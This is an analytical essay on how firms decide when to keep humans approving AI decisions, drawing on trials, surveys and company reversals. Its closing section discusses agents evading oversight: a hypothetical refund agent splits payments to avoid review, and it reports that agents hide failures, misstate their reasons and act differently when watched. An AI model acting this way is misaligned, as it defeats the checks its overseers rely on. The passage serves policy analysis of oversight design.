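For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a field experiment with a recruitment company that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. About 70,000 applicants had an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire.

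Applicants in the AI group received 12 per cent more job offers, were 18 per cent more likely to start a job, and were 17 per cent more likely to start and still be there after 30 days. The last two figures are nearly equal, so new employees from the AI group stayed at about the same rate as the others. The gain therefore came from finding more people who could do the job. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

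An employer that hires badly pays to train someone who soon leaves. When it wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant bears the harm, and the employer may never learn of the mistake. American discrimination law applies whether a person or a program rejects the applicant, but it does not generally require a person to make the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does require this in some cases.

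The researchers had human recruiters decide in both groups so that they could compare the interviews fairly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the firm trusted AI to ask questions but not to judge the answers. The researchers measured how well the AI interviewed, but didn't test how well it would have chosen candidates. A company would have divided the work this way whether it doubted the AI's judgement or feared a discrimination claim.

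The older study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li comes closer to showing whether human control follows error rates or legal blame. The firms it studied let managers overrule a hiring test, even though managers who did so often tended to make worse hires. Concern about legal blame could explain this, but so could managers' preference for choosing their own staff.

### Breast screening

Radiology has better recent data than legal drafting, and its largest trial is in breast screening. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. MASAI, a trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to a system in which an AI first scored each scan for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist then read each scan, or two if its score was among the highest, and all of them could see the AI's marks.

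The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual two readers, and gave about the same share of false alarms. The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. These figures measure the AI and radiologists together, so they don't show how the AI would do alone.

A missed cancer harms the patient first, and the hospital or its insurer may have to compensate her. American federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and this would still apply if an AI never missed a tumour.

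The second radiologist is better evidence than the first. Once one doctor has signed the report, there is someone to answer for it, and another signature adds little. A hospital that pays for a second reading is therefore mostly paying to catch mistakes. The same applies to the travel company. Suppose it hires a second reviewer, who also costs £4 per refund and catches 60 per cent of the errors that the first one misses. She is worth 0.6 × 0.4 × *p* × £2,000 per refund, so she pays for herself only if the agent gets more than about one refund in 120 wrong. An observer can't infer an error rate from one approval, since the company may want only a named person, but two approvals suggest that it expects a fair number of mistakes. (Some firms require two people for payments to prevent fraud by staff, and for them this inference fails.)

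In MASAI, AI replaced the second reader for most scans but not the first. The AI's low error rate explains why it could replace one reader, and legal blame explains why the other stayed.

Comparing countries makes legal blame look less important. American radiologists are often sued over missed breast cancers, yet usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Sweden has traditionally used two, even though its no-fault insurance scheme compensates injured patients without requiring them to prove that a doctor was careless. If hospitals added readers mainly to protect themselves from blame, one would expect American hospitals to use more readers than Swedish ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two countries also differ in cost and in how often they screen women.

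### How the cases score

| Case | What people still do | Fit with the reliability view | Fit with the blame view | Does it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Decide trades, while fixed-rule programs run without approval | Good | Poor, because liability is similar for both kinds of software | Partly, in favour of reliability |
| Prescribing | Approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions, then review afterwards | Fairly good | Poor after the first stage, because liability stays the same | Partly, in favour of reliability, although the state had to agree to the plan |
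| Driverless trucks | Ride in PACCAR's trucks without driving, but not in Aurora's newest ones | Poor for PACCAR's observers, good for Kodiak's | Fairly good for PACCAR's observers | Weakly, in favour of blame |
| Hiring | Decide after an AI interview | Good | Good | No |
| Breast screening | One radiologist reads most scans where two used to | Explains why the second reader goes | Explains why the first one stays | Partly, with support for each |

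Overall, reliability explains human control somewhat better than legal blame does. Where legal blame stays constant but people's role changes, as in trading and prescribing, the role varies with how well anyone can check the AI. Blame is most useful for explaining why one last person remains, particularly where a law or a business partner requires it.

I would not put much weight on the count, though, and neither should a regulator.

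The five cases differ in too many other ways to show whether human control follows error rates or legal blame. In most of them, a state, a supplier or a team of researchers chose the level of human control, not the firm that uses the AI.

### Changing the law but not the AI

A cleaner test would change who is liable while keeping the AI the same. Economists have studied doctors this way. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, found that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5 to 9 per cent in American states that limited malpractice liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied military hospitals, where active-duty service members cannot sue over their treatment but family members can sue over theirs. The hospitals spent about 5 per cent less on inpatient care when the patient could not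 sue, and patients did no measurably worse. Fear of blame led doctors to provide more care than their patients needed, but the extra care was a small share of the total.

A study of AI could follow the same plan. Suppose 80 of every 100 clinics in each of two countries have a doctor approve an AI's advice before patients see it. One country then caps the damages for wrong advice. A year later, 50 of every 100 clinics in that country still have the approval step, compared with 70 in the other. The fall of 10 that both countries share probably comes from better AI or higher wages, and the further fall of 20 in the country with the cap is the effect of the law.

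Some of that effect would still reflect errors, because a cap on damages lowers *L*. Comparing clinics with different error rates would help show how much. If the cap cuts the cost of each error by £2,000, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors becomes worth £12 less per case where the AI errs once in 100 cases, but only £1.20 less where it errs once in 1,000. Clinics that weigh expected losses should therefore be much more likely to drop reviewers where the AI errs more often. If both groups drop them at the same rate, they were probably paying for protection from blame rather than fewer mistakes. The effect of repealing a rule that requires a person, as the EU may do for some automated decisions, would be easier to interpret because repeal doesn't change *L*.

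From 9 December 2026, EU countries are due to apply a new Product Liability Directive, which counts software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. The directive does not cover a business's purely financial losses, so researchers could compare AI that can injure people, such as software that reads scans, with AI that processes invoices. If makers of scan-reading software start to require a clinician's approval in their contracts, as PACCAR asked for an observer, and makers of invoice software add no similar requirement, liability is the likely cause.

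The directive's timing will make this harder to study. Companies have known about it since 2024, and it applies only to products that reach the market after the deadline, so a hospital may get new liability rules and a new version of the software at the same time. Researchers would learn the most from makers that keep selling the same version.

Aurora's contracts may provide a smaller test. In its present service, Aurora controls the trucks, holds the operating permit and carries the insurance, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). From 2027 it plans to move customers to a subscription. They will buy, run and presumably insure their own trucks, and pay at least $0.85 a mile for the driving system. The haulage company Hirschbach plans to put 500 of these trucks into service in 2027 and 2028. An observer earning $30 an hour in a truck that averages 60 miles an hour would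 add 50 cents a mile, more than half the minimum subscription price. If Hirschbach paid that much to put people in trucks that Aurora had been running with nobody aboard on the same roads, its new exposure to blame would explain the decision far better than the quality of the driving would.

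## How human control changes with experience, competition and failures

A haulage firm might put people in its trucks or take them out because liability changes, but also because it gains experience with an AI system, watches its competitors or has an accident. If firms keep people mainly because AI is new to them, human control should decrease as they get used to it. So far, that has only partly happened. Many firms now check an agent's finished work rather than each action, but there is no sign that they are dropping their bans on autonomous decisions in high-risk work, and a few have brought people back.

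### The expected path

Many managers expect to approve everything an AI does at first and later supervise it from a distance. Cognizant is moving its own agents in this direction, so that a person sees only the flagged cases, and Utah's pilot sets out similar stages for AI prescriptions.

The travel company could do the same in three steps. At first its reviewer reads all 4,000 refunds a month, which costs £16,000. Later she reads only the 1,000 largest, for £4,000, and eventually an auditor checks 200 a month for £800. The company has cut its spending on review by 95 per cent, yet at every step it could truthfully say in a survey that people oversee its agent.

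Some approval steps may never follow this path. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, told TechTarget that certain legal, regulatory and ethical decisions need a human to make the final call, however well the agent handles routine work. Mike Kazmier, head of AI at the software group Banyan, compared agents to very clever five-year-olds who occasionally run in front of a car, and saw no chance of companies letting AI run entirely by itself.

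*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) also replaces a five-level model of AI adoption, which two of the researchers had previously published, with eight separate scales. The change followed interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecoms, defence, banking and aviation. The scales include how much authority an agent has, how well the surrounding system contains it and how people oversee it. A higher level on a scale is not necessarily better. The team hypothesises that trouble comes from a mismatch, with an agent being dangerous when it has more authority than the safeguards can support and causing needless friction when it has less, but has not yet tested this quantitatively.

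Two of the interviews show how much these organisations differ. One architect works on driver-assistance systems with a target of one failure in 100 million hours. A carmaker would need about 300 million hours without a failure to be reasonably sure of meeting that target. Driving 1,000 test cars for eight hours a day, it would need about a century, so experience alone will never justify removing the other safeguards. At a government ministry, by contrast, 94 per cent of staff already used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the study can't show which situation is more common.

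### What large American companies told KPMG

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveys leaders of American organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue every quarter. In the September edition of its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), 61 per cent said they were "not yet comfortable with autonomous agents" and would require human oversight, up from 45 per cent a quarter earlier. The share of organisations that had deployed agents also rose over those three months, from 33 to 42 per cent.

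Newcomers could account for at most 9 percentage points of this 16-point rise. An organisation that has just deployed its first agent is at the start of the path, so a wave of such organisations would raise the share that require oversight even if all the experienced ones were relaxing it. But deployment rose by only 9 points, so the share would have risen by the same amount if every new deployer had adopted the requirement that quarter and nobody else had changed.

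KPMG reported four measures for managing the risks of agents, and all four rose by 16 to 19 points. One of them was buying agents from trusted technology suppliers, which has little to do with human approval. Leaders may have become more careful in general, or the new respondents may have chosen more answers from the list.

The wording also combines a feeling with a policy. A bank that is comfortable with its agents but needs a person for legal reasons has no accurate option and may well tick this one. Bryan McGowan, who leads KPMG's US work on trusted AI, told CIO Dive that companies were strengthening their controls "not because the technology demands it, but because the stakes do". In the refund model, that means a larger *L*, the loss from an error, rather than a larger *p*, the error rate.

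KPMG's published results for the next four quarters do not update the 61 per cent figure. They do follow two related measures, with gaps.

| KPMG survey | Not comfortable, will require human oversight | A person validates outputs but not each action | Bars autonomous decisions in high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 45% | 25% | – |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 61% | 42% | – |
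| First quarter of 2026 | – | 57% | 43% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | – | 52% | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | – | – | 49% |

(A dash means that KPMG's published results give no figure. For the fourth quarter of 2025, KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) reports only that nearly half of organisations used human-in-the-loop controls in high-risk workflows.)

The share of organisations where a person validates outputs but not every action roughly doubled in a year. This level of control looks like the middle of the expected path, and the figure would count both companies that loosened control after approving every action and those that tightened it after checking nothing.

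Bans on autonomous decisions in high-risk uses are easier to interpret, since a company with such a ban has decided in advance not to delegate certain work. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found that 43 per cent of companies had these bans in March, and KPMG reported 49 per cent in September. With about 200 respondents in each survey, chance could easily produce a six-point rise. The absence of a fall is more telling, because the proportion of leaders confident that they could manage AI's risks at scale rose from 57 to 73 per cent in the last of those quarters. Leaders seem to have become more confident without giving up the bans, and some may be confident because of them.

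KPMG reports that 47 per cent of the 204 leaders in the June survey said a conflict with legal or regulatory requirements leads their company to override an AI's output, and 43 per cent named a confidence or quality score below a set limit. Leaders therefore cited legal risk and doubt about reliability almost equally. A third said their companies override case by case, without formal criteria, so those companies will find it hard to know when they can safely stop overriding the AI.

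All of these figures are rough. In September 2025, 76 per cent of leaders expected people mainly to manage and direct AI agents over the next two to three years. The figure fell to 27 per cent in the next survey and rose back to 57 per cent by March. Large companies do not change their expectations that often, so much of the movement probably comes from differences in who answered. *AI at Scale* gives the sample for that quarter as 130, although its tables add up to 305. For March 2026, the main report gives the share of organisations using a person to validate outputs as 57 per cent, while KPMG's press release, *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), reports that 63 per cent require human validation, up from 22 per cent a year earlier.

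*Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports the largest change in the series, but also the least certain. It says the share of technology companies barring autonomous decisions in high-risk uses rose from 22 to 67 per cent in a single quarter of 2026, and attributes this to a KPMG survey released in October. KPMG's own summary for that quarter mentions technology companies setting safeguards around higher-risk uses, but gives no percentage. KPMG's previous technology survey, of 100 leaders, did not report this share, but it did give 67 per cent for two other measures: companies that had deployed agents, and companies that found human oversight skills a challenge. The jump may be real, but it needs to be confirmed by KPMG's full results before anyone relies on it.

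### Changes to live systems

The technology news site VentureBeat asked respondents whether their companies let agents change live systems without human review once automated tests have passed. In July 2026, 75 per cent of respondents whose companies used autonomous agents said they either allowed this for some changes or were working towards it within a year. That share fell to 56 per cent in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent, or about 49 of the 118 relevant respondents in August.

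July may have been unusually high. Machine Learning Times, which republished the June results, puts the share allowing or working towards unreviewed changes at two-thirds. If that figure counts the same kind of company, the drop from June to August was about 11 points instead of 19.

VentureBeat also polled a separate group of self-selected readers and panel members each month, rather than following the same companies. Fifty-three per cent of August's 140 respondents had the final say over buying AI, compared with 44 per cent in July. This difference does not explain the result, because the share fell even further among those respondents, from 88 to 61 per cent. More worryingly, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in ways that nobody measured.

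Failures are a plausible cause of any real change. Of the August respondents whose companies test agents and other AI features before release, 61 per cent had seen at least one pass its tests and then fail in front of customers during the past year. The share could be this high even if few updates fail. A company that releases 40 updates a year, each with a 2.3 per cent chance of going wrong, has a 61 per cent chance of at least one failure. Still, the figure shows that a passed test is not enough to justify removing the reviewer, and the companies seem to have concluded the same. They were using more evaluation tools while becoming less willing to rely on the tests alone.

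The July results in VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* show that companies whose agents had passed a test and then failed were the most likely to remove people from the loop. This casts doubt on the idea that failure makes companies more cautious. These companies might have blamed the test and bought a better one. It is at least as likely that removing people led to the failures, because agents that make many unreviewed changes have more chances to fail.

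Several security incidents involving AI agents made the news in the summer of 2026, but no survey shows that they caused the shift, and Plumb notes that the data do not establish any cause. Companies' spending plans also changed little. The share of respondents who expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability was 31 per cent in July and 30 per cent in August.

Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reports that the cloud consultancy Caylent found 98 per cent of business leaders would let agents make changes to live systems autonomously under specific conditions. Only 2 per cent said that no safeguards would be enough. An executive could belong to both the 98 per cent and VentureBeat's 42 per cent, by accepting the idea in principle but doubting that the company will meet the conditions soon. Together, the results suggest that few companies regard human approval as permanent,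 but many don't expect to drop it soon.

### When the supplier removes the approval step

In the same month that VentureBeat's respondents became more cautious, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, including the Team plan for small businesses. Since 14 August 2026, these sessions have run in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. The automated classifier that had outperformed Anthropic's paid testers checks each action in place of the user.

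Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking for approval. The user has moved from approving each action to deciding on the difficult ones, much as at Cognizant.

Administrators still had to switch on auto mode for organisations on the Enterprise plan and for companies that reach Claude through the API or a cloud provider. Anthropic wanted to give them time to review the change, and planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organisations' default changed.

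A default like this makes usage records harder to interpret as evidence of trust. Experienced users had already been giving up approvals, and those who changed the setting did so by choice. After August, someone who lets every action through may never have opened the settings. Companies that switched auto mode on themselves provide better evidence. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. Gusto adopted it because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards turning permission checks off altogether, so for some of those engineers the classifier meant more control than they had before.

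At Adobe, agents in auto mode build and check web pages, and engineers review and approve the code only once, at the end.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because users chose their own mode and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions at three times the rate of manually approved ones, such harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode.

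The programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. But he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looked like part of an ordinary test. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which would replace the approval step with limits on what an agent can do.

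### Use that outruns control

Companies may also lose control of AI without deciding to. The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed senior AI executives and concluded in September 2026 that organisations' processes and controls were not keeping up with their deployment of autonomous systems. EY (2026) lists "shadow AI", which employees use without their company's permission, among the growing risks. EY sells help with such controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is compatible with KPMG's finding that leaders have become more confident, since executives can be confident in the systems they know about while employees use others.

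Official controls appear to be slow as well as incomplete. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives between April and June 2026, and 75 per cent said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). A manager whose approved project is held up by the compliance department has a reason to try an unapproved tool, so a company with strict rules can still have weak control over how its staff use AI.

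Supervising from a distance also requires somebody who can stop the system within minutes. Without that, a company does not really have a human on the loop, even if its policy requires one. In Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if it went over budget. Stopping one misbehaving agent is presumably quicker. But if the travel company's agent began paying every refund twice, a delay of three working days would let through about 550 double payments, at 4,000 refunds a month.

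### Competition and cost

Competition could lead firms to remove reviewers even if nobody's trust in AI changed. Suppose a rival of the travel company starts paying refunds instantly. The reviewer's delay now drives customers away, which costs the company an average of £3 per refund, so *h*, the cost of each review, rises from £4 to £7. If the agent gets 0.5 per cent of refunds wrong and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, each review saves £6. That no longer covers the cost, so the company will drop the reviewer, even though she and the agent perform as well as before.

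Executives do report that kind of pressure. In January 2026, 76 per cent of the leaders in KPMG's survey agreed that new companies built around AI were starting to take market share in their industry. Only 14 per cent had agreed a quarter earlier, which is too large a change to take at face value. Over the same quarter, the share of companies that kept agents away from sensitive data unless a person was overseeing them fell only from 63 to 60 per cent. That share would probably have fallen further if competition were already forcing companies to loosen control. The pressure may take longer than three months to have an effect, and nobody seems to have tested whether companies with more aggressive rivals drop their approval steps sooner.

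Large companies have meanwhile expanded their use of agents without first giving up control. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the share of organisations using agents at scale rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22 per cent among smaller ones. Approval steps may partly explain the gap, because small firms can rarely spare a full-time reviewer. But small firms also have less money for software and fewer routine tasks to hand over, and McKinsey's figures don't separate these reasons.

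Companies sometimes cut back on AI agents for reasons other than distrust. Technology Magazine's *While AI scales, capabilities are tested* (2026) reports that nearly half of business leaders in KPMG's global survey for the second quarter of 2026 said they had already scaled back agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. When a company stops using an agent because its computing bill is too high, people take the work back, which looks the same from outside as a loss of trust.

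### Firms that brought people back

McKinsey's Yee, Chui and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies were rehiring people where agents had failed, but did not name any. The news covers companies that restore human control after a failure but not those that quietly drop an approval step, so the number of known reversals is weak evidence of which way most companies are moving. The details of individual cases are more useful.

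Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept the assistant, and by November 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff, more than before the reversal.

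Klarna gave customers a way to reach a person instead of the assistant, but it did not have staff check the assistant's answers before customers saw them. The stated reason for offering a person was doubt about quality, but some customers want to talk to one even when the software is right. That preference has nothing to do with errors or blame, so Klarna could keep human staff long after its AI stops making mistakes.

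Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed itself much faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were in fact rising, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

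Even the bank's own figure hardly supported the cuts. If a call-centre worker takes 40 calls a day, 2,000 calls a week is the work of ten people, not 45. The bank had overestimated how much work the bot would save, which is a different mistake from overestimating how often it gave correct answers. It corrected the mistake only after the union challenged it. Without a union, the bank might have taken longer to notice, and customers would have had to wait on the phone in the meantime.

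In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called its retail engineers to a meeting about a run of outages, after its website and app had failed for several hours that month. An internal note listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the contributing factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

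A company would act this way if it doubted the combination of AI and an inexperienced user, rather than AI in general. Senior engineers could apparently keep using the same tools without a second signature. This policy also fits Anthropic's finding that experts get better results from Claude Code than novices do. But Amazon disputed parts of the report, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. If that is right, a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would have applied to at most one of the outages.

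## What firms' caution does and does not justify in oversight rules

A company that adds a sign-off rule after an outage can drop it a month later. A law that imposes the same rule on every company is much harder to undo, so legislators need better grounds for it than a manager does. One argument takes those grounds from firms' own behaviour:

1. Firms keep a person in charge of certain actions, such as payments and decisions about customers.
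2. Firms know their AI systems better than regulators do.
3. The risks that firms guard against are the ones the public cares about.
4. Human approval reduces those risks.
5. The law should therefore require human approval for those actions.

The argument is attractive because it lets a regulator copy the people who run AI systems every day, and who lose money when those systems fail, instead of judging any system herself. All four premises are partly true. The claim that firms guard against the risks the public cares about is the weakest, because firms have little reason to prevent harm that falls on other people.

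### Whether there is a common practice to copy

Many large companies let AI do a lot without a person in the loop. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of the five kinds of AI covered, more than half of respondents said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. The figure was highest for conversational AI and virtual agents, at 59 per cent.

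A defender of the argument can reply that these figures cover AI in general. Some of that AI is simple software that copies invoice numbers, and acting within set rules could mean paying any refund under £50. A company can allow both and still have a person approve every large payment. The argument therefore has to be limited to the few actions that firms guard most closely, which in British finance are trades, payments and decisions about customers.

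But most of the British firms don't let agents take those actions at all, so their practice can't be used as evidence that human approval makes agents safe enough to take them.

A rule would also change little at firms that already do what it requires. It would mostly affect the companies that rolled out AI fastest, and their problems go beyond missing approvals. Pogorelec reports that 25 per cent of respondents at companies that had rolled out AI quickly described a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. A company that doesn't know which of its agents can make payments can't require those agents to get approval first.

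### What firms know about AI they did not build

The travel company has firsthand evidence that its agent can pay a refund twice, which no regulator has. But firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey said they had deep knowledge of AI developed in-house, compared with 24 per cent for suppliers' systems. Suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024.

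The ten firms with the most AI accounted for 43 per cent of all the systems in the survey, so the 53 per cent may describe a few large institutions better than a typical firm. Firms also rated their own knowledge, and few would admit to not understanding systems their own staff had built, but the gap between 77 and 24 per cent is too wide for that reluctance to explain.

A firm can count a model's mistakes without understanding how the model works. The travel company, for example, can learn a lot about its agent by checking 900 refunds. But the results of even thorough testing before launch go out of date when the supplier changes the model, and many firms are not watching for that. DIGIT reports that 94 per cent of the British firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half monitored their systems on an ongoing basis.

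Unlike any single firm, regulators can also look at many firms at once. Suppose a supplier's update makes its agent reject valid doctors' notes from one chain of clinics. Each of 50 travel companies using the agent might get two complaints and see nothing unusual, but a regulator with all 100 could see the pattern.

Britain's Treasury has designated arms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical suppliers to the financial system, and regulators were due to start overseeing them directly in July 2026. This oversight covers the resilience of their services, so it would not detect a model that had got worse at reading doctors' notes. Financial firms remain responsible for checking what they buy, but in the survey, 54 per cent had difficulty applying their usual rules on model risk to suppliers' models. Requiring suppliers to warn customers before changing a model would probably help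 these firms more than requiring somebody to click "approve".

### Harm that the firm does not pay for

Even a firm that knows its agent perfectly can drop a reviewer that everyone else would want it to keep. Suppose the travel company's agent can also cancel customers' travel insurance, and it cancels the wrong policy. The customer falls ill abroad, and her treatment and flight home cost £20,000. She recovers £2,000 from the company and pays the other £18,000 herself. As before, a reviewer costs £4 per case and catches 60 per cent of errors, and the company gets no other benefit from having a named person decide.

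| Agent's error rate | What the review saves the company, per case | What it saves everyone, per case | The company's choice | Best choice for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £12.00 | £120.00 | Keeps the reviewer | Keep her |
| 0.1% | £1.20 | £12.00 | Drops the reviewer | Keep her |
| 0.02% | £0.24 | £2.40 | Drops the reviewer | Drop her |

When the agent errs once in 1,000 cases, dropping the reviewer saves the company £2.80 per case and costs customers £10.80. At 4,000 cases a month, the company gains £11,200 and its customers lose £43,200. Without misjudging anything, the company stops paying for review once the error rate falls below one in 300, while the public would want review to continue until the rate fell below one in 3,000.

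A firm's decision to drop its human reviewer is good evidence of what the firm believes about its AI, but poor evidence of what the public needs. A decision to keep the reviewer is more useful to legislators, because if review saves the firm more than it costs, counting the losses it prevents for customers only strengthens the case for it. This inference fails if the firm keeps the reviewer for another reason, such as protecting a manager from blame, or if the reviewer wrongly turns customers away.

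The usual remedy is to make the company pay the full £20,000. It would then keep the reviewer until the error rate fell below one in 3,000, even if no regulator required it. Liability works poorly when customers never discover the mistake, can't prove it, or sue a company that has no money. A rule requiring human approval makes most sense in those cases, but regulators can't identify them from how cautious firms are.

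Too much caution can hurt people outside the firm as well. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review requested by the FCA's board, Mills (2026) found that one in five British adults were already open to AI making decisions for them. Demand was strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, where the stakes are high. Only 9 per cent of consumers use traditional financial advice. If a compulsory human approver made automated advice too expensive for the rest, they would go without it, and that harm would not appear in any firm's accounts.

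### Many agents reacting alike

A customer with a cancelled policy can complain to one company, but harm can also come from many firms that each act sensibly. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that AI agents reacting to similar information could amplify market swings and speed up movements of deposits, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. The committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited.

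A simple example shows why no single firm would take this harm into account. Suppose 100 funds each hold £1 billion of the same bonds, and each fund's agent sells some when the price drops. Each sale pushes the price down by another 0.05 per cent. One fund's sale costs it about £500,000 on the bonds it still holds, but costs the other 99 funds about £49.5 million between them. The seller bears about 1 per cent of the loss. If all 100 sell, the price falls by about 5 per cent and each fund loses about £50 million. (Whoever buys the bonds cheaply gains some of this back, but that is no help to a fund that has failed in the meantime.)

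An approval step at each fund would do little to prevent this. The employee sees an order to sell a falling bond, which looks prudent, and approves it. Her review might slow the selling, which could give regulators time to act. But people can also panic together, as they did in bank runs long before AI.

EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said AI agents might move deposits faster than banks can respond. Barr was also concerned about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. Shared models can also cause problems in slower business, such as lending. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* raises the possibility that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. If 30 lenders all used a model that underestimated how many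 borrowers default, a loan officer at any one of them would see nothing unusual in the model's recommendations.

Protection against this kind of harm has to work across the whole market. In a June speech, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash (Seers, 2026). She also called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. The Bank does not yet know how large the danger is. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes plans to test for herding that could amplify a sell-off, and the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios.

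### Mistakes and disobedience

The experiments on human review cast doubt on whether human approval reduces the risks it is meant to reduce, because reviewers miss errors and some make more decisions worse than better. A defender of required approval can reply that the law could also require the conditions under which review works, such as enough time, independent information and real authority to refuse. An inspector can check how much time a company gives reviewers for each case, even though she can't see whether they are thinking.

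That reply is reasonable for ordinary mistakes. If the travel company's agent misreads a doctor's note while trying to follow the refund terms, the case arrives in the reviewer's queue like any other, and she can catch the mistake by reading the note herself.

Unlike an agent that makes ordinary mistakes, one that acts against its instructions may avoid review altogether. Suppose a company requires approval for refunds above £500. The agent, which its developers trained to close cases quickly, splits a £2,000 refund into four payments of £500 and reports them as separate refunds. None of them needs approval, so the reviewer never sees the case. She would miss every case like this even if she caught 60 per cent of the agent's ordinary mistakes.

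Regulators take this possibility seriously. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents show how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reports in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) that Breeden, in her June speech, compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures when reporting on their work or gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones. A reviewer who relies on the agent's own summary has little chance of detecting either.

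Other checks suit this problem better. The company can compare the agent's report with the bank's record of payments, which the agent can't edit. It can cap the total the agent pays to one customer and audit refunds at random. If the agent broke its instructions in 20 of the month's 4,000 refunds, a random audit of 200 would have about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one. That chance could drop to zero if the agent could predict which refunds the auditor would pick.

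Firms' approval steps mainly reflect concern about ordinary mistakes. Managers put them where they have seen errors or can easily imagine them, and few managers have yet caught an agent evading a rule. So when a firm removes its reviewer, it has probably concluded that the agent seldom misreads documents. It may never have considered whether the agent would obey an inconvenient limit. Restrictions on what an agent can access, like Citadel's, are better evidence that a firm has thought about disobedience, although they also protect against outside attackers and ordinary mistakes.

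### What the EU, the Mills Review and Ben Green propose

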